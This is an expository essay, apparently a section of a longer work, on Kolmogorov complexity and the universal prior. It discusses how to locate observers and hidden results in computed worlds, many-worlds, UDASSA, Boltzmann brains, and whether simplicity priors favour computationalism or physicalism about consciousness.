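Yudkowsky also estimates that finding the Earth would take about as many bits as listing the positions of all its atoms. This is a much stronger claim, and it depends on how many branches the universe has. In a universe with a single history, specifying the moment takes at most 219 bits, and specifying the place need not take many more unless space is enormously larger than the part we can see. The address can approach the length of that list only if the number of branches is comparable to the number of ways to arrange the atoms. That may well be true if the wavefunction never collapses, but it doesn't follow from the shortness of the laws.

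The essay was a reply to the argument that a mind sealed off from the world can't improve itself because a closed system can't increase its Kolmogorov complexity. Yudkowsky accepts the premise (strictly, complexity can increase by K(t), as in Aaronson's coffee example) but denies that it matters. A 400-bit program might compute a civilisation that spans galaxies, which would have far lower Kolmogorov complexity than one person's brain but know far more mathematics.

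### When a system's true history stops explaining it

A simulation may be the best explanation of a state early in a run but a useless explanation of a later one, though it is equally true of both. Bennett (2018), in *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend*, explains why, using the reversible cellular automaton from the last section, which eventually reaches thermal equilibrium and looks like noise.

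Suppose that the row of cells holds 1,000 bits, and that the rule and the starting pattern together take 100. After a trillion steps, the description "start here, apply this rule, stop at step t" takes about 151 bits, of which 51 specify t. A program that copies the row verbatim takes about 1,020, including 20 to mark its length. A simplicity prior therefore favours the true history by a factor of about 2^869. At a typical step around 2^500, specifying t takes 518 bits, and the description that uses the true history is only 402 bits shorter than the verbatim copy. For typical steps, the two are equally long at about 2^900, and near 2^1000 the description that uses the true history is 100 bits longer.

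In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett estimates that a system with N degrees of freedom starts to repeat itself after around 2^N steps. Naming a random step in a run that long takes about N bits, which is also what it takes to name a state outright. The state did arise through that history, but a program that simulates the history must include the step number, so it is about as long as one that simply prints the state. The state is therefore no longer logically deep.

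The argument applies to typical steps. At exactly step 2^999, the history would still be the much shorter description, because that step number can be written briefly. The argument also assumes that the system visits a large share of its possible states, but a reversible rule can keep a particular starting pattern on a short cycle.

Bennett concludes that inhabitants of a universe that will reach equilibrium can trust their evidence about the past only by assuming, without support from observation, that they live unusually early in its history.

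### Step numbers that are huge but easy to name

Picking out a typical step requires its full address, but some steps have shorter descriptions. Li and Vitanyi give the example of 9,999,999,999,999,999, which takes about 54 binary digits to write but can also be described as sixteen nines in a row. The number 2^1,000,000 takes a million and one binary digits, but a program can compute it from the exponent, which takes only about 29 bits to specify. The difference is even larger for a tower of exponents.

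Steps close to such a number also take few bits to specify. Li and Vitanyi show that adding h to a number changes its complexity by at most about twice the number of binary digits in h. The thousandth step after step 2^1,000,000 therefore takes at most about 20 bits more to specify than step 2^1,000,000 itself. Stretches of easily specified steps like this surround every easily named number, and they occur however far the computation runs.

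Steps with short addresses are extremely rare, though. Fewer than 2^50 numbers have programs shorter than 50 bits, so among the first 2^1000 steps, fewer than one in 2^950 has an address that short. We save bits only if the state we want happens to occur at one of these steps. If any late state will do, we can choose a step with a short address, but the state we get then also has a short description, so it isn't patternless, however much it looks like noise.

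The running time is usually at least t, because the simulation has to reach step t. If t has no pattern, a k-bit address specifies a step around 2^k. If t has a short description, k bits can specify a much later step, up to the busy beaver number B(k), which grows faster than any computable function. A few computations allow a shortcut. For example, a program can compute a given digit of Champernowne's number from its position without computing the earlier digits, and can do the same for any entry in a list of all strings. For most simulations, nobody knows how to skip the intermediate steps.

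### Searching for the first item that passes a test

We can also replace the address with a test. Let q be a program that accepts x and rejects everything that comes before it in the computation. Then "run p and print the first item that q accepts" is a description of x, and

K(x) ≤ K(p) + K(q) + c.

The number t has disappeared from the formula, because the search finds it.

Factoring is a familiar example. The number 2^1061 − 1 is the product of two primes, of 143 and 177 digits. Writing out the smaller prime takes more than 470 bits. We can also describe it as the smallest factor of 2^1061 − 1 greater than 1, which takes the number 1061 (eleven binary digits) and a fixed set of instructions for trying 2, 3, 4 and so on as divisors. This description is several hundred bits shorter, but the search needs more than 10^142 divisions. Mathematicians found the factor by a much faster method,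 which takes a longer program and still a great deal of computing.

The saving depends on the larger number having a short formula. A typical product of two large primes has no such formula and is longer than either factor, so describing the smaller factor through the product would take more bits than writing the factor out. The test saves bits only if the product is already given, in which case describing the smallest factor needs only the fixed instructions.

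A test can shorten the description of a string even when the program lists all n-bit strings, where an address saves nothing. Bennett's provably deep string, mentioned in the last section, is an example. It is the first n-bit string whose total weight, counting only programs that finish in fewer than 2^n steps, is below 2^(−n/2). Describing it this way requires little more than the number n instead of an n-bit address, but the search takes memory exponential in n and doubly exponential running time, roughly 2^(2^n).

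The winner of a competition has a short description for the same reason. Yudkowsky imagines a program that simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms, an estimate of how many have ever lived on Earth, and prints the one with the highest score. Picking out a typical organism takes an address of about 146 bits, even for someone who has the program. The scoring rule alone is enough to pick out the winner, however intricate its anatomy. But the program has to run to the end to identify the winner, even if the best organism appeared early. If someone made a few million random changes to the simulated creatures, the description would have to list those changes.

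Checking a candidate is often much quicker than finding one. Fortnow compares the shortest program that prints x with the shortest program that recognises x and rejects every other string. Without a time limit, their lengths differ by at most a constant, because one can turn a recogniser into a printer by trying every string in order. With a time limit polynomial in n, the length of x, there may be no time for that search. Fortnow shows that every fast recogniser can be converted into a fast printer with only about log n extra bits if and only if there is a polynomial-time method for solving formulas in true-or-false variables that exactly one assignment of values makes true. Fortnow considers such a method very unlikely, though slightly more likely than a proof that P = NP, which would mean that every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quickly solvable.

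For most items, the shortest test is about as long as the address, because there are fewer than 2^b tests shorter than b bits and each picks out at most one item from a given computation. A test can be shorter than the address if the item has a property that can be stated briefly and that no earlier item has. If no item has the property, the search never ends, and no general method can determine in advance whether this will happen.

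### Triggers

A test works only if the result itself has a distinctive property. A trigger is a distinctive pattern next to the result, so the result can look like anything. The description is "run p until the pattern first appears, then start reading."

An ordinary program marks its result as ready by halting. The procedure that fills in the halting table runs for a busy-beaver number of steps, but its description doesn't include that number, because the machine stops when the table is finished. A simulation that doesn't stop needs some other way to indicate when the result is ready.

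The sign mustn't turn up earlier by accident. Suppose it is a row of zeros. Fortnow works out how long such rows can be in a random string. For large n, a string of n random bits will contain a row of at least half of log n zeros, but no row of 2 log n. So in a computation that produces 2^60 random-looking bits, a row of 30 zeros is too short to serve as the sign, while a row of 120 would be safe.

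Specifying the number 120 takes about 13 bits, while a numerical address in the same computation takes up to 72. If the computation is 2^600 bits long, a safe row has 1,200 zeros and takes about 17 bits to specify, compared with 618 for the address. The saving from such a trigger grows with the length of the computation. A trigger with no pattern saves nothing, because it needs about 60 bits to be unlikely to appear by chance among 2^60 bits, and the description must include all of them.

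The computation must also write the pattern in the right place, and random-looking dynamics almost never produce it there. A program can do it if its author included an instruction to do so. Agents inside a simulated world could also do it in principle, if they want someone to read what they write. Otherwise, most results have no such mark beside them, and the counting argument guarantees that most never could. A result that a short program and a short trigger pick out has low complexity, even if it looks like noise.

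Checking each new stretch of the computation for a short pattern adds little to the running time. The program spends nearly all of its time computing what comes before the pattern. If the pattern never appears, the program runs forever.

The table compares these cases for results of n bits and a program p that is much shorter than n.

| Case | Bits needed besides p | When it saves bits | Running time |
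|---|---|---|---|
| Final output of a program that halts | None | Always | Until p halts |
| Typical state among T different ones | About log T | When T is far below 2^n | Up to T steps |
| Typical entry in the list of all n-bit strings | About n | Never | About 2^n steps by counting, or about n by copying the address |
| Typical state of an n-bit system after about 2^n steps | About n | Never | About 2^n steps, against about n for a verbatim copy |
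| State at a huge step that is easy to name | The length of the name | When the state happens to fall on or near such a step | At least the step number, unless there is a shortcut |
| First item that passes a test | The length of the test | When a short test rejects everything earlier | Computing and testing every item up to that one |
| Highest scorer in a competition | The length of the scoring rule | When the rule is shorter than the address | The entire competition |
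| Result next to a trigger | The length of the trigger's description | When an easily described pattern, too unlikely to arise by chance, marks the place | Everything up to the trigger |

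## Does a simplicity prior favour vast worlds with short laws?

Occam's razor is usually stated as a rule against multiplying entities beyond necessity. Taken literally, it counts against any theory that fills the world with things nobody has seen. The universal prior instead weights programs by their length in bits, so a program that simulates a hundred billion galaxies has the same weight as an equally long program that simulates one, however much longer it takes to run. If this is the right form of the razor, a vast world is no less probable than a small one with equally short laws.

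In *Decoherence is Simple*, an essay addressed to physicists, Yudkowsky argues that Occam's razor should count laws rather than objects. People once used the razor against the idea that nebulae are distant galaxies, because it would mean so many more stars. The universe has repeatedly turned out to be bigger than people thought, so a rule that penalised size would have a poor record. Yudkowsky also imagines a spaceship that travels so far away that the expansion of the universe puts it permanently out of reach. If the razor counts laws, we should believe that the ship still exists, because its disappearance would require an extra law, whereas counting objects would favour the disappearance because it leaves fewer particles.

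The essay mainly defends the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. In the traditional account, the wavefunction follows a fixed equation until a measurement makes it collapse to one result at random. Hugh Everett proposed that it never collapses, so every result occurs, each in its own branch of the world with its own copy of the observer. Yudkowsky answers the objection that this is too many worlds by comparing them to the atoms in a gram of hydrogen. The laws generate them, so nobody has to list them one by one. In the post *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*, Aaronson reports that the physicist David Deutsch and others liken the theory to Copernican astronomy.

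Yudkowsky concedes that anything a theory must mention explicitly counts against it. In a lottery with a million tickets, "someone will win" involves a million people and "my friend will win" involves only one. But the second statement is far less probable, and a program that predicts it needs extra code to single out the friend.

Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, extends the argument to all computable universes. He imagines a Great Programmer who runs every possible program on one computer. The first program gets half the computer's steps, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. The fortieth gets only about one step in a trillion, but the Great Programmer has no time limit, and the inhabitants of a simulated universe can't notice any delay. The program that runs all the others is very short, so Schmidhuber concludes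 that computing all universes takes less information than computing a typical one, just as a program that lists every million-bit string is shorter than one that prints a typical string from the list. Including Everett's branches takes no extra information, because they are the outputs of different programs that agree up to a measurement and differ afterwards.

### Adding the observer's address

A program that prints the whole history of a universe doesn't yet predict what anyone in it will see. As explained in the last section, picking out one part of a computation usually takes extra bits, and an observer's experience is a very small part.

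Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, lists what a theory needs to predict observations: initial conditions, laws, the observer's location, any random noise, and what the observer can perceive. He compares theories by the combined length of two programs, one that computes the world and one that extracts the observations from it. The extraction program contains the observer's address and a readout rule, which the next section examines.

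We can estimate the longest address that anyone in the observable universe might need to specify their place and moment. The observable universe has a radius of about 46 billion light years and a volume of about 3.6 × 10^80 cubic metres. Present physics stops being reliable at the Planck length, 1.6 × 10^−35 metres. About 10^185 cubes of that width fit into the observable universe, and about 10^61 Planck times have passed since the Big Bang. That makes about 10^246 combinations of place and moment. Specifying one takes about 817 bits, roughly three quarters of them for the place, plus up to 20 or so to make the code self-delimiting.

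A far less precise address, accurate to a millimetre and a millisecond, would be enough and takes about 366 bits. Hutter's estimate is lower still, because he uses lists instead of coordinates. He numbers the stars in order of formation and estimates that about 3 × 10^22 have ever existed, so picking out the Sun takes 75 bits. Picking out the Earth among eight planets takes 3 more, and one person among seven billion takes 33, for a total of 111. Another 31 or so would specify one second of an 80-year life. To use these lists, however, the program needs code that recognises stars, planets and people, which adds to its length.

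By any of these methods, the address is short compared with the rest of the hypothesis. Hutter guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 characters, and that the shortest version might be a tenth as long, or 16,000 bits at eight bits a character. The address is also short compared with the data. A camera recording a million bits a second captures 817 bits in less than a millisecond.

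Hutter concludes that large universes are worth the extra bits they add to the address. Moving the Earth from the centre of the solar system to third place among eight planets added three bits to the address (and a change of coordinates to the readout), but it made the description of the planets' orbits much simpler. Doubling the width of a universe also adds three bits, one for each dimension of space, so the universal prior's penalty for size, measured in bits, grows only with the logarithm of the size. If the universe were 10^100 times wider than the part we can see, the address would grow by about 1,000 bits.

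The address is long when a world contains everything. Hutter uses Champernowne's number, from the last section, as a mock theory of everything. Its digits include a complete record of any finite universe, but at an address about as long as the record. Schmidhuber's program does much better, because an address in its list of universes is a program. To pick out our universe, we would have to supply the program that computes it, and the total description would be longer than that program by a constant number of bits. So the short program for all universes doesn't make our observations more probable. Hutter calls it a theory of nothing until we add an ordinary physical theory to it.

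### A million quantum outcomes

Suppose the experimenter in Tegmark's example from the last section measures a million silver atoms. Without collapse, the laws generate every possible record, and the address of the experimenter's own branch takes a million bits. A theory with a single, truly random history also has short laws, but they don't determine the record, so a program that outputs the record must include a million bits of noise.

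In *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, a mailing-list post, Finney (2005) uses the branch address to argue against many worlds, and credits the objection to Wei Dai, another member of the list. A many-worlds universe is so big that locating an observer in it would take an enormous program, so the theory would contribute almost nothing to the probability of our observations. But Finney is comparing many worlds with a universe whose apparent randomness comes from a short pseudorandom generator. Many worlds has no disadvantage against a truly random single history, because both need the same million bits.

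| Hypothesis | Rules needed besides the wave equation | Bits for the record |
|---|---|---|
| One random history | When collapse happens, and with what probabilities | 1,000,000 of noise |
| Many branches | How to choose a branch, and with what probabilities | 1,000,000 of branch address |
| One pseudorandom history | When collapse happens, and the generator | The seed, perhaps a few hundred |

Finney also exaggerates the length of the branch address by counting every quantum event in the history of the universe. The address has to specify only the outcomes that affect what the observer sees, because we can add up the weights of all branches that contain the same observations. In a similar example from Yudkowsky's essay, a room at 22 °C can be in an immense number of microscopic states, but nearly all of them lead to the same thermometer reading, so a prediction of that reading needn't specify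 which one the room is in.

Both theories need a rule for probabilities. Suppose each atom has a 90 per cent chance of coming out up. An efficient code then uses 0.15 bits for each up and 3.32 for each down, or 469,000 bits for a typical record of a million results. The many-worlds theory still has two branches per atom. An address that treats them equally takes a million bits and leads us to expect about half the results to be up, rather than 90 per cent. To match the observed frequencies, the address code must favour branches according to the Born rule, by which the probability of an outcome is the square of its amplitude in the wavefunction. Yudkowsky mentions the question of why we don't see 50/50 odds but leaves it open. If nobody can derive the Born rule from the wave equation, the rule adds the same number of bits to both theories.

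The million-bit terms cancel, and so does the Born rule, which leaves the simplicity argument with only the difference between a rule for collapse and a rule for choosing a branch when reading off the result. This may well favour many worlds. Finney points out that the traditional account never defines exactly when collapse occurs, and a program would have to. A theory that treats collapse as a physical process would need extra terms in its equations. But the difference is probably small enough for the choice of universal machine to matter. Some versions of the two theories also agree on the probability of every possible observation, so the shortest program that computes those probabilities is the same for both. Yudkowsky is right that the number of worlds is no objection in itself, but it doesn't follow that the short wave equation gives many worlds a large advantage.

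A pseudorandom history could do far better than either. If a short generator with a 300-bit seed produced the million results, the hypothesis would save well over 990,000 bits. Schmidhuber suggests that a short algorithm might determine the positions of electrons light years apart in a way that looks like noise to us. Hutter agrees that finding the generator would improve on present physics. In Finney's version, the seed would already have determined, before the Big Bang, every seemingly random event in our lives.

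But the universal prior doesn't make such a generator probable in advance. A program can copy random bits from its input with a very short instruction, while a generator needs extra code. True randomness therefore starts with more weight, and only a generator that reproduces the actual results could overturn this. Nobody has found one, but this is only weak evidence that none exists, because a good generator is practically impossible to detect from its output.

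### Weighting observers by their addresses

If a program for an observation consists of a world and an address, we can use its length to assign probabilities to being one observer rather than another. In *UD + ASSA*, Finney (2005) outlined such a theory, now usually called UDASSA. The name stands for "universal distribution", another name for the universal prior, and "absolute self-selection assumption". According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Dai proposed it first and later gave it up for a different approach to decisions.

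The theory deals with observer-moments, stretches of experience too short to contain any noticeable change. The measure of an observer-moment is the total weight of all programs that output it, and we should expect to find ourselves in moments of high measure. In his *Summary of UDASSA*, Finney suspects that most of the measure comes from programs with two parts: the first creates a universe, and the second, the address, selects an observer from it. Two observers in the same world share the first part, so the difference in their measure depends on the lengths of their addresses. An observer whose address is ten bits longer has about a thousandth of the other's measure. Two copies of an observer with equally long addresses together have twice the measure of one.

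Finney predicts from this that the universe shouldn't be much bigger than needed to contain us, that intelligent aliens shouldn't vastly outnumber humans, and that the future shouldn't contain vastly more people than are alive today.

The prediction about the future doesn't follow from the length of addresses alone, because later periods also last longer. With the self-delimiting code from the last section, a typical moment near the present takes about 218 bits to specify, and one around 10^100 years from now takes about 519, so a single observer at the later date has roughly 10^−90 of the measure of one today. But if we divide time into periods that each last twice as long as the one before, and assume that observers are equally common in all of them, the period around 10^100 years from now still has about a sixth of the total measure of the present one.

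### Boltzmann brains

Very late observers pose a problem for cosmology. If the universe lasts long enough, random motion will occasionally assemble particles into a working brain with false memories, known as a Boltzmann brain. Following the physicist Sean Carroll, McQueen and Müller (2026) explain in *Realism about the external world* that if the universe lasts much longer than 10^(10^66) years, Boltzmann brains would vastly outnumber ordinary ones. If we are equally likely to be any brain with our present memories, we would then almost certainly be Boltzmann brains. But in that case our beliefs about physics, including those that led to this conclusion, are probably false.

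UDASSA avoids the problem because it doesn't count all brains equally. A typical moment 10^(10^66) years from now takes about 3 × 10^66 bits to address. A verbatim description of a brain that appears then would be far shorter, so the simulated history no longer helps to explain the brain, as in the equilibrium argument of the last section.

Even an infinite number of Boltzmann brains doesn't change the result. By Kraft's inequality, the weights of all addresses add up to at most 1. Boltzmann brains with exactly our memories occupy far less than one moment in 10 to the power of 10^66, so their share of the total weight is about that small, unless they tend to form at moments with short addresses. An ordinary brain with an 817-bit address has a weight of about 10^−246, far more than all those Boltzmann brains combined.

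In a 2021 essay on UDASSA, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts its treatment of Boltzmann brains in its favour but is sceptical of the theory as a whole. One of his objections concerns identical people in numbered rooms. If the shortest way to pick one out includes the room number, a person in a room with a short number has more measure than one in a room with a long number, although nothing else distinguishes them. Carlsmith's imaginary computer uses three symbols, so each extra binary digit in the room number divides the occupant's measure by three.

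Suppose someone wakes once in room 1 and once in room 2 (10 in binary), with no memory of the other waking. On this computer, the sleeper should be 75 per cent confident, at each waking, of being in room 1. A bet that pays $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2 then has an expected gain of $5, so the sleeper accepts it both times and loses $40 whenever the experiment takes place.

With infinitely many rooms, some inequality is unavoidable, because equal positive probabilities would add up to infinity. Carlsmith accepts this and credits UDASSA with handling infinite worlds better than its rivals. He objects to large differences between people in small, finite cases.

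He also doubts that anyone can work out what the theory implies. The 817-bit address assumes a program that uses coordinates, and Hutter's 111 bits assume one that uses lists of stars and people. A program that picks at random from all observers would give different answers. We don't know which of these programs is shortest, or whether the shortest program for our experience divides neatly into a world and an address. Carlsmith also wonders why a simple program would select a human being's experiences when a quark might be easier to select. So the result about Boltzmann brains depends on the assumption that the best program locates observers in roughly the way described here.

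The post *against UD+ASSA, part 1* questions whether measure should guide decisions even if we could calculate it. It describes a bet on whether a digit is 0, in which a correct guess provides for the guesser's survivors. The digit is 0 in one universe for every nine in which it isn't, but the universes with a 0 contain so many copies of the guesser that UDASSA gives a 91 per cent chance of being in one. The writer would still guess that the digit isn't 0, because that guess would provide for the survivors in nine times as many universes.

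### Starting from the observer

The physicist Markus Müller applies the universal prior to observers without first assuming a world for them to live in. *Law without law* (Müller 2017) represents an observer's state as a string of bits that contains everything in the observer's memory and present perception, conscious or not. Its only postulate is that universal induction determines what the observer sees next. If the current state is x, the chance that the next bit is b is M(xb)/M(x), the prediction formula from the first section, rescaled so that the chances of 0 and 1 add up to 1. Müller intends this as a law of nature, not a description of anyone's beliefs. An insect at the edge of a table, for example, may have a high chance of falling even though it can't form beliefs about falling.

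The appearance of an external world can then be derived as a theorem. Take any computable world, which may include randomness, and a rule that follows one observer through it. Let μ be the probabilities that this world gives to the observer's successive states. McQueen and Müller state that, with probability at least 2^−K(μ), the observer's actual chances converge to μ as the state grows longer. If they do, everything eventually happens to the observer as if the world were really there. The lower bound on the probability of this convergence is higher for simpler worlds.

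K(μ) includes the bits needed to specify the address, because μ describes the observer's data rather than the whole world, but it leaves out the million quantum results, because μ gives only their probabilities. Müller's theory therefore favours vast worlds with short laws for the same reason as Hutter's, and on the same condition, that following one observer through them takes few bits.

Müller also has to explain why different observers share a world. If Alice watches Bob, the world that fits Alice's experience predicts what she will see happen to Bob, while the postulate determines what Bob will experience. The predictions for Alice and Bob agree in the long run, and they agree closely once Bob's state is much more complex than the program that predicts it. When this condition fails, the theory allows what Müller calls probabilistic zombies, whose own experience probably differs from what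 other people see happening to them.

Müller rejects the question of whether we are ordinary brains or Boltzmann brains. According to *Algorithmic idealism* (2024), an observer is a state that both kinds of brain may contain, not any particular brain. We can still ask what will happen next. An orderly future fits a shorter program than a sudden dissolution into hot gas, so it is more probable, however many Boltzmann brains exist. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) warns that this answer depends on accepting the theory, so it doesn't eliminate the problem for cosmology as a whole.

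McQueen, who believes in an external world, asks what the chances apply to. If a self moves from one state to the next, then dividing a brain between two bodies leaves one of them without a self. If there are only strings of bits, nothing connects one string to the next, so it is unclear what makes the transition. Müller replies that the theory doesn't need a self, and that physicists use the Born rule successfully even though they disagree about what its probabilities mean. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because physicists can test the Born rule against records that everyone can inspect, but Müller accepts that nobody else could check which copy an observer became after a duplication.

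McQueen's other objection is about Boltzmann brains. The state includes unconscious information, so a Boltzmann brain's state might contain traces of the hot gas around it, just as an insect's might contain traces of the table's edge. The brain's dissolution would then be predictable, and therefore probable. Müller answers that random surroundings have almost no correlation with the brain, and that each stream of noise it might observe is incompressible and so has a very low probability.

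That can't be the full explanation, because although each noisy sequence of 100 bits may have a probability near 2^−100, there are nearly 2^100 of them. McQueen and Müller acknowledge that the explanation is only an intuition, and that the real test is whether some short program makes both the past and the noisy future typical. One candidate follows the ordinary laws for the first n bits and then outputs noise. It has to specify n, so it is about K(n) bits longer than the program for the laws alone. For a typical state of 10^15 bits, K(n) is about 60, which gives a sudden change to noise a probability of at least about 10^−18, apart from a constant factor. The universal predictor allows the same small probability for a zero after a long run of ones, and this probability would be no larger in a universe full of Boltzmann brains than in one with none.

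## Is a hidden result costly to describe, or only costly to compute?

An address gives the place in a computed world where the observations are, but the bits at that place may not look like observations. A photograph in a computer's memory, for example, is a row of numbers until a program turns them into colours. In a hypothesis that predicts observations by computing a world, the readout rule turns the bits into observations. Like an address, this rule adds bits to the hypothesis's description, but we can often make it much shorter by letting it run for much longer.

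### A log encrypted with a 256-bit key

Suppose a short program computes a world in which a ship's computer keeps a log in English and encrypts it with a random 256-bit key. We know the address of the encrypted log and want a readout rule that prints the original. One such rule contains the decryption routine and the key. It runs quickly, but the key has no pattern, so it takes up the full 256 bits.

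Another readout rule leaves out the key. It tries every possible key in order and prints the first result that parses as English, so the test for English replaces the key, much as a search test can replace an address. This rule needs only the decryption routine, a loop and the test, so the key adds almost nothing to K. But the search may take 2^256 trials, or about 10^77. At a billion billion trials a second, that would take about 4 × 10^51 years.

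A crude test is enough to recognise the log. In ASCII, a standard code for English text, every character is a byte that begins with 0, so the test can check whether every byte does. A wrong key produces random-looking bytes, so for a log of n characters it passes with probability 2^−n. With 200 characters, about 2^56 wrong keys would pass. With 1,000 characters, the chance that any wrong key passes is about 2^−744. If the log were random bits, no test could distinguish the right key from the others, and the description would have to include the key.

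A prior can also count running time, as Levin complexity does, by adding one bit to a rule's description length for every doubling of its running time. Trying all 2^256 possible keys then adds 256 bits, as many as writing the key into the rule would. A rule that contains half of the key and searches for the rest has the same total, with 128 bits for the half it contains and 128 for the search.

| Key bits in the readout rule | Trials needed, at most | Key bits plus doublings of time |
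|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 256 |
| 128 | 2^128 | 256 |
| 0 | 2^256 | 256 |

For a single log, then, the bits added for running time cancel the bits saved by not quoting the key. This isn't true for a million logs, each with its own key. Quoting all the keys takes 256 million bits, but a program with one loop and one test can find them all. Searching for a million keys one after another takes a million times as long as searching for one. That is only about 20 more doublings, so running time adds about 276 bits in total. This works because the test can confirm each key separately. If we could recognise only the complete set of logs, the search would have to go through every combination of keys, and running time would add about 256 million bits.

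A better attack on the cipher would reduce the number of bits added for running time, though usually not by much. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview sped up an attack on a weakened version of the standard cipher AES-128 by a factor of 200 to 800. A speedup of that size removes about 8 to 10 bits. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem takes exponential time, makes no difference at this scale. One can write a key search as a problem of that kind, but Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

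A program that computes the world's whole history can also avoid the encryption in this example. The ship's computer held the log in plain English before encrypting it, so the program can read that earlier version by using a slightly different address. A result is properly hidden only if it never exists in readable form at any point in the history.

### Reading experience off physics

The LessWrong essay *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* (November 2025) is about readout rules for conscious experience. SI stands for Solomonoff induction, which is prediction with the universal prior. Computationalism holds that what it is like to be a brain depends entirely on which computations the brain carries out, so a perfect simulation on a digital computer would have the same experiences. The essay uses "physicalism" for the view that experience is some specific and fairly simple physical phenomenon,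 such as activity in the brain's electromagnetic field. It reconstructs an argument for physicalism from a talk by the blogger cube_flipper, although its writer leans towards computationalism. The argument has five premises:

1. Solomonoff induction is a good standard for rational belief, so we should believe what it would believe.
2. To predict observations in practice, we need a complete model of physics, a "phenomenal bridge" that gives the experience at any region of space and time, and a pointer to the region that is us.
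3. Computationalist bridges are complex compared with physicalist ones.
4. Physicalist bridges fit the data of experience at least as well.
5. Our theory of consciousness should be the same as our theory of bridges, for other people as well as for ourselves.

The bridge is a readout rule and the pointer is an address. If all five premises hold, we should prefer physicalism because it fits the data equally well with a shorter program.

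The argument depends mostly on the third premise. A physicalist bridge has to find a pattern in a field. A computationalist bridge also has to parse the physics, and then map electrical components to logic gates, gates to machine code, machine code to programming languages, and those to the program that simulates a person. A bridge that spells out every layer gets longer with each one, even if, as computationalists say, the number of layers makes no difference to the experience. If each of five layers took 10,000 bits, the prior odds against the computationalist bridge would be about 2^50,000 to 1.

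But a human being's observations don't pass through any software. To predict them, the bridge has to decode neurons, which it could do without describing machine code. The software layers matter only because the argument requires one bridge that works everywhere, including on computers. The essay acknowledges that Solomonoff induction is only about predicting one stream of observations, and that the second premise assumes that other places can contain experiences too. A rule gets no extra weight under the universal prior for covering cases outside the data. So the penalty for software layers comes from requiring a general theory, and a physicalist bridge avoids the penalty by implying something different about simulated people.

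The fourth premise is hard to test. Suppose surgeons changed the electromagnetic field in someone's brain but left its computations alone. The patient would report no difference, because the computations determine the report. The essay would count that as evidence for computationalism. A physicalist could answer that the experience did change but the surgery left the patient unable to notice. A commenter on *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* imagines a person whose computation stays the same while the material running it keeps changing. A physicalist bridge would need a new rule for each material to match the person's reports, unless the physicalist again disputes those reports.

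### What counts as implementing a computation?

Computationalists can also reply that the bridge doesn't have to spell out the layers. Given a short general definition of "this physical system implements this computation", a program could search for the right decoding, just as the second readout rule searches for the key. The layers would then add to the running time instead of the description length. The essay's writer has a strong intuition that such a definition exists, but says that nobody has solved the problem and that the definition might be simple to state but uncomputable. In that case no program could use it. Even a computable definition would remove the whole penalty only if it were no longer than the physicalist's rule. The writer finds that hard to believe, since both bridges start from physics.

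Most definitions are too broad. Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, describes a device with a knob, a switch and a pointer. The pointer moves to y when the knob is at b and the switch is at c, and stays at x otherwise. The device is an AND gate if b, c and y all stand for "true", and an OR gate if they all stand for "false". Each of the eight ways to assign the labels gives a different logical function, so picking one takes three bits.

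Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, give a general definition. Let g be a step of the computation, and f what the physical system does in the same time. The system implements the computation if there is a code such that, for every state y of the computation,

decode( f( encode(y) ) ) = g(y).

Encoding a state, letting physics run and decoding the result must give the same answer as doing the computation. Many systems meet this condition for infinitely many computations at once. If nothing limits the decoder, one can even read a chess game off a waterfall, because the decoder can work out the moves itself.

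One remedy is to prefer simple codes. *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* requires the physical system to respond to interventions as the abstract machine would respond to different inputs, and then ranks rival interpretations by their Kolmogorov complexity. This fits the universal prior, which is also based on length in bits. But Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so no program can reliably find the simplest interpretation, as the essay's writer feared. A program could instead return the simplest one it finds within a time limit, but the choice of limit would then affect which systems count as conscious.

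Wolpert and Korbel suggest limiting the decoder's time instead, for example to a polynomial in the length of the input, so that it can't do any significant computation itself. Where the computation being decoded is harder than that, they would allow the decoder comparable power. Such a limit would exclude some of Stoica's more surprising cases. In one, a program that runs on a single number also encodes its runs on every other number in a range, but extracting them takes a very long computation. The limit would still allow the AND gate to be read as an OR gate, because swapping "true" and "false" is quick.

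### Encrypted minds

Aaronson's *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* describes a thought experiment by his former student Andy Drucker. Someone runs an encrypted simulation of your brain and hides the only key in another galaxy. Anyone without the key sees a computer shuffling what look like random strings. The question is whether the computer is producing your consciousness.

The experiment relies on fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. An older cipher, RSA, allows this for multiplication, as ACM Queue explains. RSA encrypts a number by raising it to a fixed power and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. In a toy example with a power of 3 and a divisor of 33, 2 encrypts to 8 and 4 encrypts to 31. Multiplying 8 by 31 gives 248, which leaves a remainder of 17, the encrypted form of 2 × 4 = 8.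 Craig Gentry found the first scheme that works for every computation.

In *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, the blogger jessicata (2025) bases an eleven-step argument on the thought experiment. The first three steps introduce the possible states of physics, of minds (mainly their beliefs) and of reality, which might include more than physics if, for example, we live in a simulation. Step 4 assumes that each physical state goes with exactly one mental state, so a function from physics to minds exists, though it may not be efficiently computable. Step 5 is the claim that a digital computer can be conscious.

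Step 6 assumes that homomorphic encryption can resist every computer that physics allows. In step 7, an encrypted mind with the key beside it is conscious, because the encryption is only one more layer of software. Step 8 moves the key a light year away, a centimetre at a time, and no single centimetre could make the difference. Step 9 destroys the key, which the mind could not possibly notice. So by step 10 there is a mind that knows its own beliefs, although nobody could efficiently work them out from the physical state of the universe. Step 11 offers three ways to make sense of this:

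- **Path A:** nobody could efficiently work them out from the whole of reality either, so the mind exceeds reality.
- **Path B:** reality can compute more than physics can, and has the power to break the encryption.
- **Path C:** reality contains information that is missing from physics and makes the decoding easy.

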